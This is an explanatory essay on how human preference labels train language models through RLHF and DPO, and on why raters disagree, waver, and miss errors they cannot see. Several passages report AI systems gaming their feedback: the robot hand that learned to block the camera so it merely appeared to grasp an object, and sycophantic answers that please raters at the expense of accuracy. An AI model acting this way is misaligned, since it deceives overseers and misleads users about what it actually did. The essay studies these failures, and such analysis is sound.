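# The limits of human preference data for training AI models

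## What is human preference data, and how does it train a model?

Human preference data records which of two or more outputs from an AI model a person judged better. Nathan Lambert, who writes a textbook on the subject, gives a small example in *Lecture 8* of his course. The prompt asks for the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris." Answer B is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." A rater, someone paid to judge such outputs, chooses B, and the dataset gains one line showing that B was preferred to A for this prompt. It doesn't record why the rater chose B. The rater may have wanted the context, liked the longer answer, or taken the date as a sign of knowledge without checking it.

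Developers collect thousands of these clicks and use them to train language models to produce outputs that people would probably prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shaped chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often click quickly, and they judge from a partial view before anyone has acted on the answer. How much these limits matter depends on how training uses the clicks.

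### Why developers ask for preferences

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks that have no score. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. People can demonstrate some tasks instead, but they can't demonstrate all the behaviour they can recognise, such as the right way to move a simulated body with many joints and a nonhuman shape. So the researchers showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

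A person could not have scored every move, because the learner needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to predict which clip the person would choose, and used its predictions as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. A reward model is meant to reduce the need for human feedback in this way, but as a result most of the reward is extrapolated to behaviour that no person looked at.

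When preference training moved from robots to language, it kept the assumptions that people have preferences, that numbers can capture all of them, and that a higher score means better behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces these assumptions through economics, psychology and control theory. It also lists assumptions that practitioners make by habit, without a specific argument for them, including that choices between pairs are a suitable basis for human values, that one model can represent many people by pooling their choices, and that shifts in preference over time and context do no harm.

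Representing preferences as a single number is usually justified by a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem applies only to preferences that meet certain conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert holds that essentially none of these conditions are met in RLHF. The scores can still predict choices fairly well, even if they don't measure any quantity in a person's head, but without those conditions the theorem doesn't guarantee that raising a score gives people more of what they want.

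### From clicks to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, is the source of the standard recipe for language models. The team started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so each comparison takes little work, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

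The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To link these numbers to clicks, the team used a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The gap between the scores equals the log odds, rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). A 70% preference for A therefore implies a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a 90% preference implies about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

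Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the model gives A a 70% chance, the loss is 0.36 when the rater clicks A and 1.20 when the rater clicks B. If raters click A seven times out of ten, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3). Ouyang and colleagues could afford only one contractor for most comparisons, so the model has to learn a figure like 70% from many similar pairs. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training group and 69.6% of those made by raters outside it.

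The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, every answer in a comparison may be wrong and the model can still learn from the pair. The formula also treats a split vote as a sign that the answers were close. Seven raters who love A and three who hate it produce the same gap as ten who could hardly tell the answers apart and split 7 to 3. The formula also implies that the rate of rater mistakes approaches zero as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, so they built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, but the InstructGPT loss includes no such adjustment.

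Next the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this would carry the model towards text unlike anything the raters had compared, where the scores mean little. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise became:

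score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

The constant β sets how strongly training limits the model's drift from its starting point. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when they use responses from the current family of models, so as a second safeguard, teams collect new comparisons from raters as the model changes.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that if training reaches the optimum of this objective, the model's odds of giving A over B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β). For the earlier 70% preference, the odds grow by a factor of 7/3 when β is 1 and about 4,800 when β is 0.1. With a small β, a mild preference among raters can become near-certainty in the model, even if that preference is mistaken.

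The method worked well by the measure it was meant to improve, human preference. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full GPT-3. InstructGPT also invented information less often, which is a more independent sign of improvement. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%.

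Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to do away with the separate reward model. Rearranged, the optimum says that an answer's score equals β × ln(probability now / probability at the start), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the Bradley-Terry formula with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores:

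P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (LA − LB)))

where LA is ln(probability of A now / probability of A at the start), and LB is the same for B. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on this formula directly. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than the reinforcement learning route at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions. It saves a network and a good deal of computing. It still depends on the same clicks, and on the same theory of how people come to make them.

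### Raters and users

Raters mostly judge answers to questions that other people asked. The InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI found through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, worked largely from customers' prompts. They had to guess what the customer meant and could not see how the customer would use the answer. For a while OpenAI asked them to flag potentially harmful outputs, but it stopped because this "required too much speculation" about how people would use the text. Raters also don't bear the consequences of a bad answer, such as a higher tax bill from bad tax advice.

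Users rate their own conversations by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, picking one of two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side, or voting on Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. Some companies train on these choices, while others use them only to compare models. Users usually know why they asked the question and bear the consequences of the answer, but they rate it after reading it, before they have tried the recipe or sent the letter. They may also be worse judges because they wrote the prompt. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An answer that echoes an opinion in the prompt will most please the person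 who wrote the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that a third party, the business that builds a product on a model, may want people to spend as much time on the product as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want. A rater's or user's click does not show whose purposes the prompt served.

### Where a label parts from what people want

A label can go wrong in four places, and they call for different cures.

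A rater may pick the worse of two answers even when both are in full view, for example by assuming that a confidently stated date is correct. With more time or knowledge, the rater would have chosen the better answer.

A rater may also see too little to judge a response. Suppose a coding assistant reports that it has fixed a bug, and the rater reads the report but not the program. Careful reading does not help, because the report alone does not show whether the bug is fixed.

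Sometimes a rater has no settled preference to record. In his lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A reader may well have no opinion until asked. Arena lets voters declare a tie, but the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had no midpoint, so every rater had to lean one way. Training then reduced all eight points to a win or loss, so a rater's indifference was recorded as a preference.

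The hardest case is a preference that is real and informed but conflicts with the person's later interest. Suppose a student asks for help with an exercise the night before an exam. She sees a hint and a full solution, understands both, and prefers the solution. The label accurately records her preference, but a model trained on many labels like it will give students full solutions, and they will be less ready for their exams.

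All four cases produce identical lines in the dataset, so the reward model cannot distinguish them. An expert rater might catch the wrong date, but expertise does not help a rater see hidden code or rank the goldfish poems, and it does not help the student.

### The role of preference data in 2026

Developers now use two other sources of reward alongside human preferences. One is an automatic check, in which a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs as it should. The other is a written specification, either a set of principles or a marking scheme, that a model uses to grade answers.

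*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model with publicly available weights, describes three stages of reinforcement learning. The first and main stage uses automatically checked rewards in 21 training environments, which range from mathematics to the use of software tools. The second trains the model to repair software and uses tests to check its work. The last stage, RLHF, is intended to improve how the model follows instructions and its general manner with users. Human judgement has more influence than this order suggests, because Nvidia also used its preference-trained reward model throughout the first stage.

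That reward model differs from the one in InstructGPT in that it is itself a large language model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia uses a model of the same type, which first reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains that Nvidia chose this type because several studies had found that it generalises better than traditional Bradley-Terry reward models, which makes it harder for the model in training to exploit. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia added written principles to guide the judging on subjects such as safety. The reward model still learned from human choices, including a set of raters' comparisons, part of a collection of Arena votes and some newer preference data.

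In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that it stopped using reward models that give each answer a single score. For tasks that no simple program can check, the model being trained also grades answers, using written rubrics. DeepSeek says that this works better and needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". This is the developer's own claim, and rubrics still depend on human judgement at an earlier point, since somebody has to decide what a good answer contains.

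Much less is public about the companies that keep their models closed. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference labels in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Human preference data also remains expensive. He estimates that a small contract costs around $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, with the early batches the most likely to be discarded. Developers still buy the data because automatic checks work only on questions that have a checkable answer. Questions of tone, clarity and personal advice have none, and raters' mistakes on them are the least likely to be noticed.

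## Do raters agree with one another, and with themselves?

If a rater's choice between two answers reflects a real judgement, other raters should usually make the same choice, and the same rater should make it again on another day. Developers have often measured agreement between raters but have seldom checked whether raters agree with their own earlier choices, because in most preference datasets no one rated the same pair twice.

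### Agreement between people

The usual measure of agreement is the share of answer pairs on which two raters pick the same answer. Two raters choosing by coin toss would agree on 50% of pairs, so 63% agreement is only 13 points above chance, out of a possible 50.

The best-known figures on rater agreement come from three projects. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or the more harmful of two replies. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the InstructGPT contractors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) covers an earlier OpenAI project in which contractors compared summaries.

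| Data | Who was compared with whom | Same choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues) | Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Contractors who labelled the training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Contractors who labelled none of it, with one another | 77.3% |
| Summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | Contractors and researchers, on one shared subset | 77% |
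| Summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | Contractors with one another | 72% |
| Summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | Researchers with one another | 73% |

Bai and colleagues call their own figure poor, but suspect that the roughly 320 examples behind it were an unlucky sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on those examples than on the full test set. They had chosen not to filter workers by label quality. They selected workers mainly by how well they wrote, let them decide what "helpful" meant, and hoped that a varied dataset and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking. A later test on the same dataset, HH-RLHF, found even lower agreement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through the crowdwork site Prolific to judge short pairs, and their choices matched the recorded ones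 only 56.1% of the time.

Selecting raters carefully doesn't clearly help. Ouyang and colleagues screened the contractors who labelled their training data, and according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) the screening favoured people who agreed with the researchers. The group that reached 77.3% agreement had not been screened this way. Researchers on the summary project did not agree with one another especially well either. Their agreement ranged from about 65%, when both summaries came from the same model, to about 80%, when a person had written one of them. It reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice things they had missed, or only taught them to apply the same standard.

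Some projects ask raters to pick the best of four answers. Chance agreement is then 25%, compared with 50% for a two-way choice, so their agreement rates look worse than they are. The survey reports that in an early study by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on such choices, which is 47% of the way from chance to full agreement and equivalent to about 73% on a two-way choice. But they agreed with their raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, which is 17% or 28% of the way from chance to full agreement.

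Some of this disagreement may be random error, meaning mistakes that favour no particular kind of answer and shrink with averaging. Suppose every pair has one better answer and each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 72% of the time, p is about 0.83. A majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a fourth rater of the same accuracy on about 78% of pairs. On the summary project, the most common label from three contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for single labels, so random error explains that result well.

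However, the same figures would appear if nobody made mistakes and, in each pair, 83% of people preferred one summary and 17% preferred the other. Agreement rates therefore cannot show whether the minority made a mistake or had different tastes.

Raters can agree and still be wrong. Bai and colleagues told their workers to reward only honest replies, but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Raters who all favor links will agree with one another, and averaging their ratings will preserve the mistake. An error like this, which skews ratings in the same direction across raters, is called a systematic error.

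### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, using the individual labels that are usually lost when a developer publishes only the combined verdict. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers called a pair diverging if the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it overstated how much the raters agreed.

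Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes. The most common was a difference in length, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Format played a part in 20% of the MultiPref pairs and 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and prompts with two reasonable readings in 20% and 22%. MultiPref raters also disagreed about when a model should refuse a request and how it should word the refusal. Errors that some raters missed or minded less than others played a part in only 14% and 24%.

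Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater error. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because they inferred the causes by reading the answers and agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied. A rater may prefer the long answer about necklaces because they enjoy detail, or because they wrongly take length as a sign of expertise. The second reason is a mistake, but both would be counted as a difference over length.

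Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Disagreement of this kind doesn't show that the raters value different things. *Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some support for this. Its crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when one question covered both helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Part of the original disagreement was probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

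Disagreement also appears when people score a single answer. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated the behavior of AI assistants, giving each response about five ratings. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320, on a coefficient where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement.

Reward models reflect only part of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. On average, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, 1.22 points when they diverged and 0.86 points when most of them saw a tie. A model trained on the reward model's scores is therefore pushed fairly strongly towards one answer even when raters were divided.

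### What averaging hides

When groups of raters want different things, the answer that earns the highest reward may lose a direct vote. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, then B, then C, and the other 40% rank them B, then C, then A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| | A | B | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
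| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. But if the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, B wins the most comparisons overall, because everyone prefers it to C. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the highest score to the answer with the most wins, because its best fit must predict as many wins for each answer as that answer received. With C's score set at 0, A gets about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A.

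Voting theorists call this total the Borda count. It isn't obviously a worse rule than a majority vote, since 40% of raters put A last and none put B last. But a developer who fits the formula may not realise that it applies this rule. The winner also depends on which other answers happened to be in the comparison. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Adding C makes B the winner, even though no rater prefers C to B.

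Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) proposed distributional preference learning to deal with differences between raters that the data doesn't record. The method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and a wide range can indicate that people disagree about the answer. Zhang and colleagues built reward models on a similar principle. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs of answers that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

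These models still assume that each rater has a preference. If some raters had none and picked a response only because the task required it, a wide range of scores would make their indecision look like a difference in values.

### Agreement with oneself

Having raters judge the same items twice could help show whether they disagree because their tastes differ or because their own choices vary. Suppose two raters agree with each other 73% of the time. If each also repeats their own earlier choices only 73% of the time, inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement, since two people with the same tastes who wavered in the same way would disagree as often. If each repeats their earlier choices 95% of the time, most of the disagreement reflects a lasting difference between them. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeat ratings needed for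 this test.

Survey researchers have faced the same problem since the 1960s. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to have no stable opinion. An answer that someone gives only because they were asked, without having an opinion, is called a non-attitude. People who know a subject well also give such answers to questions they have not considered before.

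Psychologists have found that people often form a preference when asked for it, based on whatever considerations stand out. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. People may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. They also choose differently when a treatment is described by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% death rate. The survey of RLHF notes that preferences about model outputs can likewise conflict across different types of feedback.

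Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this research to sort raters' responses into four categories. Non-attitudes carry no information about what a rater values. Constructed preferences carry some, since they show which considerations can sway the rater, but a new wording may reverse them. Measurement artifacts come from the rating process, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or skips the text. Genuine preferences stay fairly steady over time and across wordings, and fit the rater's other views.

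The researchers propose to tell these apart by repeating what should be the same question. A rater can judge the same pair weeks later, judge a reworded version, see the two answers in the opposite order, or answer several questions about the same value. For two-way choices, the score is the share of repeats on which the rater chooses the same answer, and a score near 50% suggests guessing. For ratings out of 100, two scores can count as the same if they differ by no more than, say, 15 points. These checks would not detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive", because that rater's answers would be consistent.

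A label can still be useful when the rater is inconsistent. Someone who picks A 75% of the time may have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. They object to treating it the same way as an answer that reflects no preference or one that depends on the order of the options.

### Repeat ratings in PRISM

The researchers applied their scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Some replies appear more than once, and the team found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. A third gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply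 that only repeated the prompt.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, including the reply about West, which a rater could see as balanced or as evasive. They attributed four cases, including the repeated prompt, to the rating process, and one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also couldn't observe what the raters were thinking, so they classed an answer as a non-attitude largely when they themselves could think of no reason to care about the reply. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The researchers matched cases by prompt, reply and model, but not by the earlier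 conversation. One rater who scored a chatbot's "You're welcome!" at 100 and then at 50 may have been thanking it for better advice the first time.

The overall rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. In the paper's main table, a rater's scores for two near-identical PRISM items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In an appendix with a much larger pool of pairs, the rate is about 55%. PRISM's fine-grained scores seem unstable by either figure, but neither measures how often a rater would reverse a choice between two answers. A rater who changes an answer's score from 60 to 80 may still prefer it to an answer that scores 30.

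### Wording and harm ratings in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of such a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

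When people rated two wordings of the same request, their individual inconsistencies cancelled out in the averages for one request but not for another. The first asked how a security researcher finds weaknesses in an app. 22% of people gave its two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The second was for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. There, 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, including one who gave one version 100 and the other 0, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not have closed that gap, because the wording moved them in the same direction. Calling this inconsistency assumes that the two versions are equivalent. A single researcher made that judgement, and a careful reader might find one version more reckless.

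The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by about 13 points. This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated how widely the rater's scores varied within the theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same size from that rater's own scores:

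inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random group

A value near 1 means that knowing the theme does not narrow down the rater's scores. Most raters had values below 1, and they did not divide neatly into good and bad. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation between them.

However, a high value can also result from careful rating, because the requests within a theme differ. If a rater distinguishes a student's question about privacy from a plan to stalk someone, their scores will vary more within the theme than those of a rater who scores both the same.

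The more consistent half of raters rated requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13.19 points. If both halves had rated equal numbers of requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points. The comparison does not show that the stricter raters were right.

To count changed verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half, rather than from all raters, changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The researchers do not explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. Some requests near the threshold would change sides whichever raters were drawn, so comparing the consistent half with random halves would be a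 fairer test. The results do show that inconsistent raters can also lean in one direction, and a developer could not remove that lean by collecting more labels. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

### Defending an answer one rejected

Wu tested whether people keep track of their own choices for even a few seconds. Each of the 50 participants judged 20 pairs of answers. After half the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and participants had to give a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. It did not label the answer or show the alternative, so participants had to rely on memory. They failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original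 experiment, which used faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

In one case, a participant compared two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star. They chose the one that traced the name to Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness, which was not in the answer they had chosen.

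A written reason, then, can be a poor guide to why someone chose an answer. But people who fail to notice a swap may still have had a preference. In 69 of Wu's 200 cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though the page showed the other answer. In only 42 did the reasons draw on the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to place, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models did most of this sorting, with some manual checks, so the exact counts are uncertain, but many participants evidently remembered something of their first judgement.

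Nine participants also noticed swaps but didn't object to any during the task, and described them only in a questionnaire at the end. They may have assumed that the website had a fault, or decided that the swaps weren't worth mentioning.

The pairs may have made the swaps easy to miss. Participants matched the dataset's original labels only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that the answers in many pairs were closely matched. The task also differed from ordinary rating work, where both answers often stay on the screen and raters usually don't have to explain their choices. Each swap came after the click, so it did not affect the choice. Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pairs again, and lists that test as future work.

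Accepting a swap may still affect later choices. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face carried the new preference into later choices. If the same happens with text, a rater's first preference may be real but easy to replace.

### Could working conditions shift preferences?

A rater's choices might also change with stress, tiredness or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such an effect. They use the term rater state for a person's emotions, attention and self-control at the time of rating. If this state affects choices, the data records an average over all the states that raters were in:

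P(A preferred to B) = average over states s of P(A preferred to B in state s)

Suppose that rested raters prefer a blunt answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and distressed raters 40% of the time. If distressed raters supply three quarters of the labels, the recorded preference for the blunt answer is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40%, or 45%. The reward model will learn to favour the soothing answer, and more labels from the same workplace will only reinforce this. If raters' good and bad days instead balance out around a stable preference, the effect is like random error, and averaging reduces it.

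Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate or label harmful content. There is much less about people who rank chatbot replies, although some workers may do both. Public datasets often lack reliable rater identities and usually don't record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day, so an outside researcher would struggle to tell a tired rater from one who likes soothing answers.

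### Clear differences and close calls

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably judge a pair of answers consistently when one is clearly better. They worry more about inconsistency on questions of values, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or offers the right kind of emotional support.

The agreement rates fit this view. The researchers who compared summaries agreed more often on easy pairs than on hard ones. In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, student raters agreed 86% of the time about which answer was less harmful and 70% about which was more helpful. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data, two raters agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement on which of two answers was better was only 72%, counting half a point when just one of them called a tie. Chance may explain part of the gap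 between those two figures, because two raters who each accepted 80% of answers at random would still agree 68% of the time.

As models improve, the differences between their answers become less clear. An early model may give one answer that makes sense and one that doesn't, while a better model gives two good answers that differ mainly in tone or detail. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted workers' choices less accurately when both replies already had high scores, partly because such replies were rare in the training data and partly because good answers are harder to tell apart. They expected further training to bring diminishing gains once a model's answers reached that level.

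## What do raters miss when they see only a short or partial view?

Even consistent raters can be wrong if they all judge from the same incomplete view. The developer may show them only part of the work, or they may not have time to check what they are shown.

### Judging from short clips

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips. They gave their contractors one or two sentences of explanation per task. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. At that pace, 5,000 labels took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

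When clips were very short, raters spent a while just working out what was happening. Past a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in line with the length of the clip, while the system learned less from each extra frame. The researchers therefore tried to use clips just long enough to reach that point.

Short clips were enough to teach a backflip, but not the arcade game Qbert. Christiano and colleagues compared real raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher game score. The system trained on the program's choices eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the score itself, but the system trained on people's choices never learned to beat the first level. The program had the score for each clip, whereas a person had to infer from a second or two of play whether the game was going well. They suggest that short Qbert clips are confusing, although differences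 between contractors may also have contributed.

In some of the robot tasks, the original reward penalized turning the joints with too much force. The researchers removed this penalty because raters can't see force in a video. That made the test of the method fair, but the owner of a real robot would still care whether it was straining its motors.

OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The rater watched through a single camera, which made depth hard to judge. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

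From one angle, a hand hovering in front of an object can look almost the same as a hand gripping it. If the other clip showed the hand off to one side, the rater had good reason to choose the clip in which hand and object overlapped. Watching again would not have helped, and a second rater would probably have made the same choice. Christiano and colleagues describe an interface that let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare, but a rater would use that option only after noticing that something was missing. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, but only after someone had discovered what the hand was doing.

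### Cheap and costly checks in text

A rater can read all of a chatbot's answer and still not know whether it is true. Suppose a rater compares two answers about whether it is safe to take two medicines together. They can quickly see which answer is longer, which has neat headings, which is worded more confidently and which agrees with what they already believed. But to check a stated dose, they have to find a reliable source and read it. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the rater will notice that a dangerous side effect is missing only if they already know about it or think to look for it.

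A rater has some reason to rely on quick signs such as length and confidence, because people who know a subject can often say more about it and say it more confidently. These signs are less reliable for a language model, which can write a long and confident answer whether or not the facts are right.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much errors in a text affect the scores raters give it. The researchers collected 900 texts, mostly written by AI models, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements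 of the material in the prompt lowered it by much less.

Raters might give factual errors little weight because they don't mind them or don't notice them. A second experiment suggests that they often don't notice them. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

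| Style | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They found about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in the ordinary responses, and less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The cautious responses contained the fewest errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers trusted them least.

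Misstatements of the prompt followed the same pattern. Crowdworkers found them in 2.6% of assertive responses and the researchers in 19.3%. A rater could have caught these errors by rereading the prompt, without looking anything up.

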